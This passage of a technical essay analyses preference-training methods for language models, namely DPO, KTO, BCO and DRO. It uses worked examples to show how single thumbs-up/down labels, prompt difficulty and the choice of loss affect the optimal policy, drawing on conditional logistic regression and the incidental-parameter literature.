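It reaches its minimum where σ(Δ) = p, so that the model's predicted preference matches the observed share. If a and b are the only possible responses, the odds of a under the best policy are

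π(a|x)/π(b|x) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/β) · π_ref(a|x)/π_ref(b|x)

Suppose 60% prefer a, the reference policy gives it a probability of 20%, and β = 1. The odds of a after DPO are 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, a probability of about 27%. DPO raises the probability of the majority's choice but still produces the minority's choice most of the time, which Ethayarajh and colleagues count against it.

KTO receives the same judgements split into single labels, so a gets a "good" 60% of the time and b 40% of the time. With equal weights of 1, its average loss is

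1 − 0.2 σ(β(u_a − z₀)) + 0.2 σ(β(u_b − z₀))

where u_a and u_b are the log ratios of the two responses. Raising u_a and lowering u_b both reduce the loss, whatever the reference policy prefers. From this Ethayarajh and colleagues concluded that the optimal KTO policy always produces a.

The current text keeps the result about DPO but makes a weaker claim for KTO, that a training step makes *a* more probable relative to *b* if the weights are equal and the reference point, z₀, is held fixed during the update. The old conclusion does not follow if z₀ is the exact KL divergence, because z₀ then changes with the policy. In this example with β = 1, the loss is about 0.900 when the model always produces *a* and 0.890 when it produces *a* 90% of the time. The weaker claim does not establish where KTO's loss is lowest, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the model will always produce the majority's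 choice.

Defenders of DPO can reply that 27% is the correct probability for response a. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% preference corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.41, and with β = 1 the target policy for that difference gives response a exactly this probability. The penalty for drifting is meant to keep the policy near the reference when the evidence for moving is weak. A developer who wants the majority to count for more can lower β. At β = 0.1, the setting that Ethayarajh and colleagues used for both methods in most of their experiments, the same preferences raise the probability of response a to about 94%. The majority's choice becomes the more likely response once β falls below about 0.29.

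At β = 0.1 and a 60% majority for a, DPO still favours the minority's choice, b, if the reference policy makes b more than 58 times as probable as a. Whole responses can easily differ by this much. Twenty extra tokens (words or pieces of words), each with a probability of 0.8, make a response about 87 times less probable. The theorem's condition could therefore hold for many real pairs. This would be less significant than it seems, because a long answer also has far more near-identical variants, and the low probability of one exact string is a poor measure of how often the model gives an answer of that kind.

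Whether the majority should always win depends on why annotators disagree. If the 40% of judgements that favour output b are mistakes, the model should always produce output a. But if 40% of people really prefer b, the policy described in the first KTO theorem would never produce what they want, and it would treat a 55% majority the same as a 95% one. Ethayarajh and colleagues caution that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

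Every label in Theorem 4.3 began as a comparison, so the theorem can show only that KTO might make better use of noisy comparisons. The advice in the conference version fits this. Ethayarajh and colleagues call KTO the natural choice when the feedback is already binary, especially if good and bad examples are imbalanced. When comparisons have little noise and few contradictions, they expect DPO to work better because KTO tends to underfit.

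## Whether prompt difficulty distorts single labels

Suppose a chatbot answers prompts in two styles, A and B. Annotators approve of A's answers 90% of the time on easy prompts and 40% of the time on hard ones. They approve of B's answers 80% and 30% of the time, so A is ten points ahead on both kinds of prompt. But the chatbot tends to use A for prompts that look hard, and only 20% of A's answers are to easy prompts, compared with 80% of B's. If a developer pools the labels, A's approval rate is 50% (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40%) and B's is 70%, so training on the pooled rates would teach the chatbot to favor B, the worse style.

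Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. It can't happen when annotators compare an A answer with a B answer to the same prompt, because the difficulty is the same for both. Under the threshold model, the log-odds of approval for A and B differ by 0.81 on easy prompts and 0.44 on hard ones. A would therefore win about 69% of comparisons on easy prompts and 61% on hard ones, so B could not come out ahead on any mix of the two.

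Single labels can also avoid the reversal, for example if the chatbot assigns styles to prompts at random. If it flips a coin for each prompt and half the prompts are easy, the pooled approval rates become 65% for A and 55% for B, which is the right order. But the gap is too small. The log-odds differ by only 0.42, less than on either kind of prompt, because mixing easy and hard prompts flattens the curve that relates reward to approval. This matters for preference training because the target policy depends on the size of the gap.

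The other remedy is a model that takes the prompt into account. A developer who knows which prompts are hard can compare A with B separately on hard and easy prompts. In preference training nobody marks the hard prompts, but the policy takes the prompt as input and could learn which kinds of question usually get a thumbs-down. This remedy works only if both styles appear on prompts of similar difficulty. If A appeared only on hard prompts and B only on easy ones, no adjustment could separate the effect of style from the effect of difficulty. The remedy also fails if difficulty depends on something outside the text, such as how many times the user has already asked.

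### What the labels can identify

Data *identify* a quantity if an unlimited supply of the same kind of data would leave only one possible value for it. Finding the target policy requires the reward differences r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂). Whether single labels identify these differences depends on how many responses to each prompt the annotators see and on what the developer assumes about the threshold.

The easiest case is a prompt with many labels on each of two responses. As in the sleep example, the log-odds of the two approval rates then differ by the reward gap, because the threshold cancels:

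log-odds(y₁) − log-odds(y₂) = [r(x,y₁) − τ(x)] − [r(x,y₂) − τ(x)] = r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)

Prompt difficulty therefore does no harm here, however large it is.

The subtraction works only if both approval rates are based on the same threshold. Suppose half the annotators are strict, with a threshold of 2, and half are lenient, with a threshold of −2. The two sleep answers, with rewards of 1 and 2, then have overall approval rates of 61% and 74%. The log-odds of those rates differ by 0.60, although the true reward gap is 1. Calculating the rates separately for strict and lenient annotators would give the correct gap, so a developer should record who gave each label.

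At the other extreme, annotators see only one response to each prompt and the threshold can be anything at all. An approval rate of 73% for the short sleep answer fits a reward of 1 with a threshold of 0, but it fits a reward of −5 with a threshold of −6 just as well. The same trick works for a whole dataset. Take any rival reward function r′ and set

τ′(x) = τ(x) + r′(x,y) − r(x,y)

where y is the one response to x that annotators saw. Every label then has the same probability as before. Since any reward function whatever can explain the data, the labels carry no information about reward differences, and collecting more of them does not help.

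Random assignment still works in the example with two styles because it rules out thresholds that would make the prompts on which annotators saw A harder, on average, than those on which they saw B. The developer can then learn that A earns more approval on average, but not whether A is better on a particular prompt. The developer also can't work out the size of the reward gap without knowing how widely the thresholds vary.

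Chatbot thumbs data usually has only one response per prompt, so in practice the argument depends on a third case, in which reward and threshold change smoothly between similar prompts. Suppose annotators labeled the short answer to "How can I improve my sleep quality?" and the long answer to "How do I sleep better?" If switching prompts changes r(x,y) − τ(x) by at most 0.1 for the same answer, the difference between the two answers' log-odds of a thumbs-up is within 0.1 of their true reward gap. A large dataset contains many such near-duplicate prompts, and a neural network pools their labels automatically.

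Smoothness is an assumption, and small changes in wording can break it. "Find positive whole numbers with x² + y² = z²" has easy answers such as 3, 4 and 5. If the squares are changed to cubes, there are no solutions, and nearly every response that offers numbers deserves a thumbs-down. A model that treats the two prompts as similar would attribute the difference in labels to the responses, when it comes from the question. Collecting more data with one response per prompt would not reveal the mistake, because a threshold that can vary freely between prompts could always explain the same labels.

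### Discordant labels are comparisons

If the data contain two responses to each of many prompts, a developer needs only one label per response and does not have to assume smoothness.

Under the threshold model, the odds that a response is good rather than bad are e^(r − τ). Write r₁ and r₂ for the rewards of the two responses, and suppose that the annotator labels them independently. The two ways in which the labels can differ then have probabilities in the ratio

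P(y₁ good, y₂ bad) / P(y₁ bad, y₂ good) = e^(r₁ − τ) / e^(r₂ − τ) = e^(r₁ − r₂)

Dividing the first probability by the sum of the two gives

P(y₁ is the good one | the labels differ) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, even though the annotator labeled each answer separately. In the sleep example, with a threshold of 0, the annotator approves only the long answer 23.7% of the time and only the short answer 8.7% of the time. When the labels differ, the long answer is therefore the approved one 73% of the time, the same share it wins in direct comparisons. If the threshold falls by 3, the two figures drop to 1.8% and 0.7%, but the long answer's share is still 73%.

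A developer can therefore give discordant pairs to DPO as if they were comparisons. If the model of the labels holds, they lead to the same target policy as real comparisons would. Of the three things that "pairing" can mean, only sampling two responses per prompt is necessary on the data side, and the annotator doesn't have to be asked to compare them.

Statisticians have long used this calculation, which they call conditional logistic regression. *Analysis of Covariance With Qualitative Data* (Chamberlain, 1980) applied it to grouped data, such as siblings from one family or repeated observations of one person, where each group has its own unknown level. In a later handbook chapter, Chamberlain traces the approach to Georg Rasch's work on intelligence tests in the early 1960s. A test-taker's ability shifts the odds of a correct answer on every item, just as an approval threshold shifts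 the odds of approval for every response. Conditioning on the number of correct answers removes the effect of ability and leaves the differences between items.

Epidemiologists use the same method for matched case–control studies. They match each patient with a healthy person of, for example, the same age and neighbourhood, and ask which of the two had been exposed to a suspected cause. Comparing within the pair cancels the background risk they share. The manual for Stata, a statistics package, documents one command for both matched case–control data and grouped data of Chamberlain's kind. A matched pair always has one case and one control because the researcher chose it that way. A forced comparison likewise always has one winner, whereas two single labels produce a winner only when they differ.

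The derivation assumes that labels are independent. An annotator who has just read an excellent answer may judge the next one more harshly, and the two labels then no longer share a threshold. Chamberlain counts this assumption as a weakness of the method, along with the requirement that the probability have the same form for every observation in the group. Both would fail if, for example, annotators judged long answers more erratically than short ones.

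The cancellation is also exact only for the logistic curve. With Thurstone's normal curve, the long answer would win 83% of discordant pairs if the threshold lay halfway between the two rewards, but 89% if it lay at 0. Chamberlain (2010), in *Binary Response Models for Panel Data*, proved that if the observed predictors have a bounded range and nothing restricts the group's level, only the logistic curve allows identification. Davezies, D'Haultfœuille and Mugnier (2023) call this a converse of Rasch's result. The choice of curve affects the size of the gap more than its direction, because the better response wins more than half of the discordant pairs under any curve that rises with reward.

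### A separate threshold for every prompt

A developer could keep all the labels and estimate each prompt's threshold along with the rewards, but this gives the wrong answer even with unlimited prompts.

Neyman and Scott (1948) explained why in *Consistent Estimates Based on Partially Consistent Observations*. They distinguished *structural* parameters, which affect an unlimited number of observations, from *incidental* parameters, each of which affects only a few. In preference data, the reward function's parameters are structural and each prompt's threshold is incidental. Every new prompt adds a new threshold, so the thresholds remain poorly estimated, and their errors can distort the estimates of the reward function's parameters.

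In one of Neyman and Scott's examples, an instrument measures each of many different quantities a few times, and the aim is to estimate the instrument's precision. With two measurements of each quantity, maximum likelihood (choosing the parameter values that make the data most probable) gives a variance estimate that converges to half the true value as the number of quantities grows. For another problem, fitting a line when both variables contain measurement errors, they noted that at least two measurements in each series appeared necessary except in a special case.

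Single labels err in the opposite direction, by overstating the gap between rewards. Suppose each prompt has two labels and its own freely fitted threshold. When the labels agree, a sufficiently high or low threshold fits them perfectly, so they don't affect the rewards. When they differ, the best-fitting threshold lies halfway between the two fitted rewards. If those rewards are Δ apart and the better response wins by getting the higher label, each label has probability σ(Δ/2). The fit therefore matches σ(Δ/2), instead of σ(Δ), to the observed share of wins. In the sleep example that share is 73%, which gives Δ = 2 although the true gap is 1. Chamberlain reports Erling Andersen's general result that the estimate converges to twice the true value.

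Doubling the gap has the same effect on the target policy as halving β, which in the sleep example raised the long answer's probability from 40% to 65%. A network that could memorise a separate offset for every training prompt would risk the same error. Conditioning on discordant labels avoids this error because the threshold never enters the formula. Chamberlain also describes a model that gives the group levels a probability distribution, which may depend on the predictors. For preference data, this would mean assuming how difficulty varies across prompts. The model can then use concordant labels, but the accuracy of its estimates depends on the assumed distribution.

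When a developer splits comparisons into single labels, every prompt contributes one "good" and one "bad", so no prompt looks harder than another. But each label now depends on the response it was compared with instead of a threshold, and that other response is different for each of the two. Splitting many comparisons of the sleep answers gives the long one an approval rate of 73% and the short one 27%. Their log-odds are 1 and −1, again a gap of 2. Experiments that use split comparisons, including those of Ethayarajh and colleagues, therefore can't measure how much prompt difficulty distorts real thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, because the comparisons have already removed that distortion.

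### How often the labels differ

Conditioning on discordant labels removes the threshold but discards every pair whose labels agree. Suppose two responses have approval rates of 95% and 80%, a reward gap of 1.56. Their labels differ with probability 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 23%. If the same gap were centred on the threshold, the approval rates would be about 69% and 31%, and the labels would differ 57% of the time. Collecting 100 discordant pairs would take about 870 labels in the first case and 350 in the second, whereas every forced comparison yields a winner.

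Sampling more than two responses per prompt reduces the waste. If each response has a 90% chance of approval, two labels differ 18% of the time, but eight labels include at least one "good" and one "bad" 57% of the time. Conditional logistic regression extends to such groups. If exactly one of three responses is good, for example, the chance that it is y₁ is

e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + e^(r₃))

and the threshold has again disappeared. If all the labels agree, the prompt still contributes nothing.

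The reward model learns mostly from prompts of middling difficulty, because very easy and very hard prompts rarely produce discordant labels. If the reward model is flexible enough and the label model is correct, this selection does not bias the result, but it leaves little evidence about very easy and very hard prompts. If the reward model can fit only some prompts well, it will fit the middling ones best.

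### One comparison per prompt

Comparisons also have limits, since even unlimited votes on one pair of responses to a prompt identify only the difference between their rewards. Those votes provide no information about a third response to the same prompt or about responses to any other prompt.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that reward modelling is far from the setting for which Bradley and Terry designed their model. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two language models, 130 models took part in over 1.7 million comparisons, an average of more than 26,000 each, which is ample for estimating one score per model. In reward modelling, each response usually appears in only one comparison, so N responses give only N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores from random comparisons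 would require a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as N log N.

Reward models work anyway because they learn a function from embeddings to rewards instead of estimating a separate score for each response. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that summarises the prompt and response. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a neural network trained on comparisons recovers the true reward differences over most of the embedding space as the data grow. These conditions include that the true reward varies smoothly with the embedding and that few comparisons have nearly certain outcomes, because the size of a reward difference is hard to estimate when one response almost always wins.

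When there is little data per prompt, both formats thus depend on smoothness across similar prompts. Single labels need the reward minus the threshold to vary smoothly, while comparisons need this only of reward differences within a prompt, so the prompt-level offset can jump without affecting them. If two nearly identical questions differ greatly in difficulty, the jump distorts conclusions about style drawn from single labels, but comparisons on each question remain valid. I think this is a real advantage for comparisons, but a smaller one than is implied by the claim that labels confound difficulty with quality and comparisons need no assumptions.

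How well comparisons generalise depends on which responses annotators compare. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) analyse this in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* using two quantities. The *margin* is the reward gap between two responses. *Connectivity* measures how well the compared pairs can expose errors that would matter on the test data. Two candidate reward functions may disagree about the compared pairs and about test responses to the same prompt. Connectivity is the lowest ratio of the first disagreement to the second over all pairs of candidates. If two functions agree on every compared pair but disagree on the test responses, connectivity is zero, and the comparisons cannot show which function is right.

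If a table gives each response its own free score, comparisons determine the relative scores of two responses only if a chain of comparisons connects them. Suppose annotators compared sleep answer A with B, and C with D. A developer could add 10 to the scores of both A and B without changing the predicted result of either comparison. Comparing B with C would connect the two pairs. Each single label is a noisy comparison of one response with a threshold, so single labels connect all the labeled responses to a prompt as long as that threshold stays the same.

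Pukdee and colleagues combine the two quantities in a lower bound on the share of test pairs that a trained reward model ranks correctly. For any gap k greater than zero,

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a gap of at least k) − D · C / (k² · connectivity)

where D is a constant and C depends on the size of the dataset and the flexibility of the model. Doubling the connectivity halves the second term, while doubling k cuts it to a quarter, provided the test pairs have gaps that large.

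In simulations with 16 items and a known reward function, Pukdee and colleagues found that larger margins improved accuracy most when data were scarce. Connectivity fell when rejected responses were much too good or much too bad. Low connectivity reliably predicted poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Choosing rejected responses to raise connectivity helped only when margins were large enough.

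They also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets and tested all of them on pairs from UltraFeedback, with another reward model supplying the correct answers:

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

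SHP has the smallest margin but beats the two safety-focused datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to SHP's higher connectivity. UltraFeedback does best, with a large margin and fairly high connectivity, but it also benefits from matching the test data. Four datasets are too few to settle how much each factor matters, and PKU-SafeRLHF is no less accurate than HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity. Still, the eight-point spread shows that sharing a prompt within each pair does not make comparisons from one set of prompts equally useful on another.

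### Difficulty that does not cancel

So far, prompt difficulty has meant a shift that applies equally to all responses. A prompt can also be difficult because its answers are hard to judge, and subtraction does not remove this difficulty.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models attention as a multiplier on the reward gap. The log-odds of a comparison are b · Δ plus a default tendency, where Δ is the reward gap the annotator would see after full deliberation and b measures how much attention the comparison receives. Suppose one answer to a medical question contains a subtle error, so the true gap is 2, but hurried annotators have b = ¼. With no default tendency, the log-odds are 0.5, and the better answer wins 62% of the time. A gap of 0.5 with full attention (b = 1) would produce the same win rate. Xing proves that comparison data alone can't generally separate reward,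 attention and default tendencies.

If b is the same for every pair of responses to a prompt, the ranking stays correct but the gaps shrink. With β = 1 and a reference probability of 20% for the better answer, the policy would give that answer 29% of the time instead of the correct 65%. If b varies between pairs, even the ranking can be wrong. Xing gives an example in which A is better than B, both are better than C, and the majority is right about every pair. Annotators readily notice that B beats C but barely notice that A beats C, so the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B above A.

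Xing finds more cyclic preference in Chatbot Arena votes than sampling noise would explain. Uneven attention would produce this pattern, but so could genuinely cyclic tastes or voters asking different kinds of question. Single labels would not avoid the effects of inattention, which would flatten approval rates in the same way.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, observe that a binary choice gives only the direction of a preference, so standard training relies on generalisation between comparisons to learn its strength. They estimate strength from response times, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. But some annotators are faster than others, and some tasks take longer to read, so ranking all the times together would go wrong much as pooled approval rates do. Their method ranks times only within groups, such as the comparisons made by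 one annotator. On synthetic data, it needed 61–83% as many comparisons to match an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

Sun and colleagues question whether the two responses in a comparison should share a prompt. They propose drawing two prompts at random and asking which response better answers its own prompt. For example, an annotator might have to decide whether an answer about sleep is better than one about pasta.

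Sun and colleagues start from the fact that two responses from the same model to the same prompt are often almost equally good, so annotators frequently pick the wrong one. If the rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, they pick the better response about 67.5% of the time. Responses to different prompts tend to be further apart in quality, because the prompts' average rewards also vary. If those averages are normally distributed with variance 3, annotators are right about 77.8% of the time. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of reward distributions, cross-prompt comparisons are on average at least as accurate as same-prompt ones.

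Sun and colleagues then tested the idea with six language models on two datasets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. An existing reward model, used as the annotator, provided 40,000 noisy comparisons for each main test. They trained new reward models on these comparisons, used them to pick the best of 500 responses to each test prompt, and scored the chosen responses with the original reward model. Training on cross-prompt comparisons gave substantially better results than on same-prompt comparisons.

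Cross-prompt comparisons helped most when the responses to the same prompt had similar scores. To create such pairs, Sun and colleagues scored ten responses to each prompt and kept the middle two. Same-prompt comparisons of these pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model, while cross-prompt comparisons worked much better. The advantage shrank when they paired the best response with the worst. Random pairs had reward gaps similar to those of the middle-ranked pairs, which suggests that ordinary preference data may also lack variety.

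These results show that the benefit of comparing responses to the same prompt does not always outweigh the drawback of smaller reward gaps. They are weaker evidence about human annotators, because the simulated annotator had a score for every response on a single scale. It could therefore compare sleep advice with a pasta recipe as consistently as it compared two pieces of sleep advice. To compare answers to different questions, a person would have to decide how good an answer each question allows. The simulated scale is also questionable if the original reward model was trained on same-prompt comparisons, as reward models usually are, because its zero level for each prompt is then arbitrary.

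A cross-prompt comparison also reintroduces the offset that comparisons are supposed to remove. If annotators judge each answer against what they expect for its prompt, the log-odds of preferring the first are

[r(x₁,y₁) − τ(x₁)] − [r(x₂,y₂) − τ(x₂)]

which is the difference between two single-label log-odds. The thresholds belong to different prompts and don't cancel. In the earlier example of a chatbot with two styles, suppose annotators compare a randomly chosen A answer with a randomly chosen B answer, whatever the prompts. A wins only 34% of the time, although it is the better style on both easy and hard prompts. Assigning styles to prompts at random would correct the order, just as it does for single labels.

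## Whether single-label methods reach the same optimal policy

A training method can miss the target policy even when its data identify the reward differences. Its loss uses the data in one particular way, and a different policy may minimize that loss no matter how many labels the developer collects.

An invented example allows an exact comparison of the methods. A prompt has two possible responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, and β = 1. Annotators label the two equally often, approving the first 95% of the time and the second 80%. If the threshold is 0, the rewards are the log-odds of approval, 2.94 and 1.39. The gap of 1.56 makes the first response 4.75 times as probable as the second under the target policy, so its probability is 0.83. All results for this example are original calculations from the methods' formulas, not taken from the papers that introduced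 the methods.

DPO reaches the target here. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first response is preferred in 83% of comparisons, so the DPO loss is lowest when the first response's implicit reward is 1.56 higher than the second's.

### A constraint on the implicit reward

A pointwise loss uses each response's implicit reward as a score in its own right, but the implicit rewards for one prompt cannot take just any values. Writing s(x,y) for the implicit reward,

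Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(s(x,y)/β) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) = 1

because exp(s/β) is the ratio of the trained policy's probability to the reference policy's. The average of exp(s/β) under the reference policy is therefore 1 for every prompt, whether the prompt is easy or hard. In particular, the implicit rewards cannot all be positive, since a model that makes some responses more probable has to make others less so.

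Suppose a developer trains the implicit reward directly as the logit of a good/bad classifier, using the standard cross-entropy loss. To predict approval rates of 95% and 80%, the classifier needs logits of 2.94 and 1.39, but then the average of exp(s) would be 11.5, which violates the constraint. The best approval rates the model can predict under the constraint are 53% and 47%, and it then gives the first response a probability of only 0.56.

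Adding an offset c(x) to the implicit reward fixes this, making the logit s(x,y) + c(x). With c(x) = β log Z(x), here 2.44, the classifier fits both approval rates exactly and the first response gets 0.83. DPO doesn't need the offset because it subtracts one response's implicit reward from the other's, which would cancel c(x).

The correct offset depends on the prompt. Suppose the data also contain a harder prompt, equally common, on which annotators approve the first response 50% of the time and the second 17%. Both rewards are 2.94 lower than on the easy prompt, so their gap and the target policy are unchanged, but the correct offset for this prompt is −0.50. With a single offset for both prompts, how strongly the model favours the better response depends on prompt difficulty. Even the best shared offset gives that response a probability of 0.60 on the easy prompt and 0.95 on the hard one.

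The constraint is looser for language models because they have far more than two possible responses, and annotators label only a tiny share of them. If the two responses to the easy prompt each had a reference probability of 1%, a classifier with no offset could fit both approval rates by raising them to 19% and 4%. The other 98% of the probability, on responses nobody labeled, would shrink. The ratio between the two labeled responses would be correct. But on the hard prompt, the same classifier would leave the better response at 1% and cut the other to 0.2%. The amount of probability that moves to the labeled responses would therefore depend on the prompt's difficulty, even if the unlabeled responses were just as good. The two-response example applies when the labels cover most of what the reference policy would produce.

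### Where KTO's loss is lowest

KTO replaces the offset with its reference point, but it also measures errors differently from cross-entropy. If annotators approve a response with probability p, and good and bad labels have equal weight, the average loss on that response is

p(1 − σ(t)) + (1 − p)σ(t) = p − (2p − 1)σ(t)

where t = β(u − z₀) is the scaled log ratio measured from the reference point. The approval rate affects the trade-off between responses only through the weight 2p − 1, which is 0.90 for the first response in the example and 0.60 for the second.

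This loss is the average absolute difference between the label, counted as 1 or 0, and the prediction σ(t). It is lowest when the prediction equals the median label, which is "good" whether 95% or 80% of annotators approve of the response. Cross-entropy, however, is lowest when the prediction equals the approval rate. Without the normalisation constraint, KTO would therefore push t towards infinity for every response with majority approval and towards minus infinity for every other response. The constraint forces a compromise because the responses' probabilities must sum to 1.

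With z₀ = 0, the compromise is the policy that maximises 0.90σ(s₁) + 0.60σ(s₂), and it gives the first response a probability of 0.60. Using the exact KL divergence as the reference point barely helps, because the loss still measures the wrong kind of error. KTO recalculates z₀ as the policy changes but, as Ethayarajh and colleagues explain, ignores that dependence when it computes an update. When trained this way with the exact value, the policy also settles at 0.60.

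If the second response's approval rate drops to 40%, its weight becomes −0.20. KTO's objective then keeps improving as probability moves from the second response to the first, so its optimum puts all the probability on the first. The target policy gives the first response a probability of 0.97 and the second 0.03. With z₀ = 0, KTO already drops the second response at a 55% approval rate, although the target policy would still use it 6% of the time.

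The same reasoning explains how KTO handles contradictory comparisons. Splitting them gives the majority's choice a positive weight and the minority's an equal negative weight, so each update favours the majority's choice, as in Theorem 4.3. With only two responses, the updates have no other stopping point, so repeating them moves the policy entirely to that choice, even where a mixed policy would have a lower loss if z₀ were allowed to move.

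β also behaves differently in the two methods. In the target policy it is the price of drifting from the reference, so a larger β keeps the responses closer to even. The table shows the probability of the first response in the example with approval rates of 95% and 80%.

| β | Target policy | KTO with z₀ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | above 0.999 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

At β = 5, the target is close to the reference policy, while KTO's optimum gives the second response zero probability. Ethayarajh and colleagues find that in practice β affects KTO much as it affects DPO. These findings are compatible because β also scales the size of each update, and a developer who trains for one or two passes through the data stops long before reaching an optimum. A KTO model's closeness to its reference policy therefore depends partly on when training stopped.

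KTO's optimum also depends on how often each response appears in the data. If annotators see the second response four times as often as the first and the approval rates are unchanged, KTO's optimum at β = 1 gives the better response a probability of only 0.26. Cross-entropy with the right offset still gives it 0.83, because extra labels on one response make the estimate of its approval rate more precise without changing the rate itself.

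Adjusting KTO's weights on good and bad labels moves the optimum but does not correct it. This example has seven good labels for every bad one. If the developer weights bad labels seven times as heavily to equalize the totals, the second response's net weight is 0.80 − 7 × 0.20 = −0.60, and the first response gets all the probability. A weight of about 3 would produce 0.83, but it works only for this prompt, and nobody could find it without already knowing the answer.

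### BCO and the gap between two losses

BCO uses cross-entropy, which avoids the problem with medians. Its justification in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* is a theorem relating cross-entropy to the DPO loss. For a good response with implicit reward s_w and a bad one with implicit reward s_l,

−log σ(s_w − s_l) < −log σ(s_w) − log σ(−s_l)

The left side is the DPO loss on the pair. The right side is the cross-entropy of two separate labels, and multiplying it out shows where the difference comes from:

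−log σ(s_w) − log σ(−s_l) = log[1 + e^(−(s_w − s_l)) + e^(−s_w) + e^(s_l)]

Deleting the last two terms inside the logarithm leaves the DPO loss. Those terms are positive, so the cross-entropy is always greater than the DPO loss, and reducing the cross-entropy lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss.

The two extra terms shrink if the developer subtracts a suitable number δ from both implicit rewards. This *reward shift* does not change the DPO loss, because δ cancels in the difference. The terms are smallest when δ is halfway between s_w and s_l. Unpaired labels provide no pairs from which to compute this midpoint, so BCO uses a single δ midway between the average implicit reward of all good responses and that of all bad responses. It updates δ with a moving average during training.

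Cross-entropy is an upper bound on the DPO loss, but the policy that minimises it need not minimise the DPO loss. The gap between the two losses depends on the policy and shrinks as the two implicit rewards move apart, so minimising cross-entropy pushes the model to separate the responses more than DPO would.

In the easy example, the first response wins 83% of comparisons, so splitting each comparison into two single labels gives the first response a "good" label 83% of the time and the second 17%. DPO's loss on the original comparisons is lowest when the first response has a probability of 0.83. Cross-entropy on the split labels is lowest at 0.91 without a shift, and at 0.96 with δ at the exact midpoint for the prompt. The shift therefore makes cross-entropy a tighter upper bound on the DPO loss at every policy, but moves its minimum further from DPO's. The minimum at 0.96 reflects the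 same doubling of the reward gap that Andersen found for freely fitted thresholds.

With real thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, BCO does much better, for a reason that has little to do with the theorem. Cross-entropy is the correct loss for labels from the threshold model if the offset is right, and BCO's second technique largely corrects the offset.

That technique addresses a mismatch between prompts. If a chatbot writes well but codes badly, most of its thumbs-up come from writing prompts and most of its thumbs-down from coding prompts. The theorem requires good and bad responses to the same prompts, so BCO multiplies the loss on each thumbs-down by a density ratio:

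weight(x) = p⁺(x) / p⁻(x)

Here p⁺(x) is the share of thumbs-up labels that belong to prompt x, and p⁻(x) is the same share for thumbs-down labels. Each thumbs-down label gets a large weight on prompts that have few of them and a small weight on prompts where nearly every response fails.

In the example with an easy and a hard prompt, the easy one receives 72% of the thumbs-up labels and 16% of the thumbs-down labels, so its thumbs-down labels get a weight of 4.55, while the hard prompt's get 0.33. After this weighting, good and bad labels have equal total weight within each prompt, which removes most of the difference in difficulty. The log-odds of the two responses still differ by 1.56, because the weight multiplies the bad labels of both by the same factor. With exact weights, BCO gives the better response a probability of 0.80 on the easy prompt and 0.84 on the hard one, compared with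 0.60 and 0.95 for cross-entropy with the best single offset.

The remaining error comes from δ, which is still the same for every prompt. The weights are also uncertain in practice, because BCO estimates them with a small classifier that predicts from the prompt alone whether a label is a thumbs-up. The classifier's odds equal the density ratio only if good and bad labels are equally common, but a developer can correct for unequal totals by dividing the odds by the overall ratio of good labels to bad. The derivation also assumes that, for a given prompt, the good and bad responses behind the two datasets come from the same distribution.

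Both the classifier and the weighting can go wrong on unusual prompts. A classifier that mistakes the impossible equation with cubes for the easy one with squares will give the two similar weights. On a prompt with 99% approval, a thumbs-down counts about 99 times as much as a thumbs-up before any correction for totals, so a few accidental thumbs-downs can outweigh the other labels.

### Learning a value for each prompt

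A more direct solution is to learn the offset. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, introduced Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), which trains a second function V(x) alongside the policy. Its data consist of a prompt, one response and a numerical reward. With β for their penalty constant, the loss is

½ E[(r(x,y) − V(x) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)])²]

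If V(x) equals β log Z(x), the terms inside the square cancel at the target policy and the loss is zero, so the target policy is an optimum.

This policy and value function are also the only pair with zero loss, as long as the labeled responses come from a distribution that covers exactly the responses the reference policy can produce. Zero loss requires the policy to equal π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) divided by exp(V(x)/β). Because the policy's probabilities must sum to one, V(x) must equal β log Z(x). A developer can therefore train V and the policy as two separate functions without enforcing the relation between them, and the relation will still hold at the optimum. So a pointwise loss can have exactly the same optimal policy as DPO.

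An incorrect V does bias the policy. In the easy example the right value is 2.44. Fixing V at 2 gives the better response 0.77, and fixing it at 0 gives 0.62. Richemond and colleagues prove a general limit on this error:

|log(π_V(y|x)/π*(y|x))| ≤ (2/β) max_y |(V^π(x) − V(x)) · (1 − π_V(y|x)/μ(y|x))|

In this formula, π_V is the policy that results from using V, μ is the distribution that the labeled responses came from, and V^π is the best value for π_V. The bound is zero if V is right or if the labeled responses come from π_V itself. The second case explains why the problem is less familiar in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the model generates new responses as it trains and a poor baseline adds noise to the updates but no bias. Training on a fixed set of old responses requires the right baseline to avoid bias.

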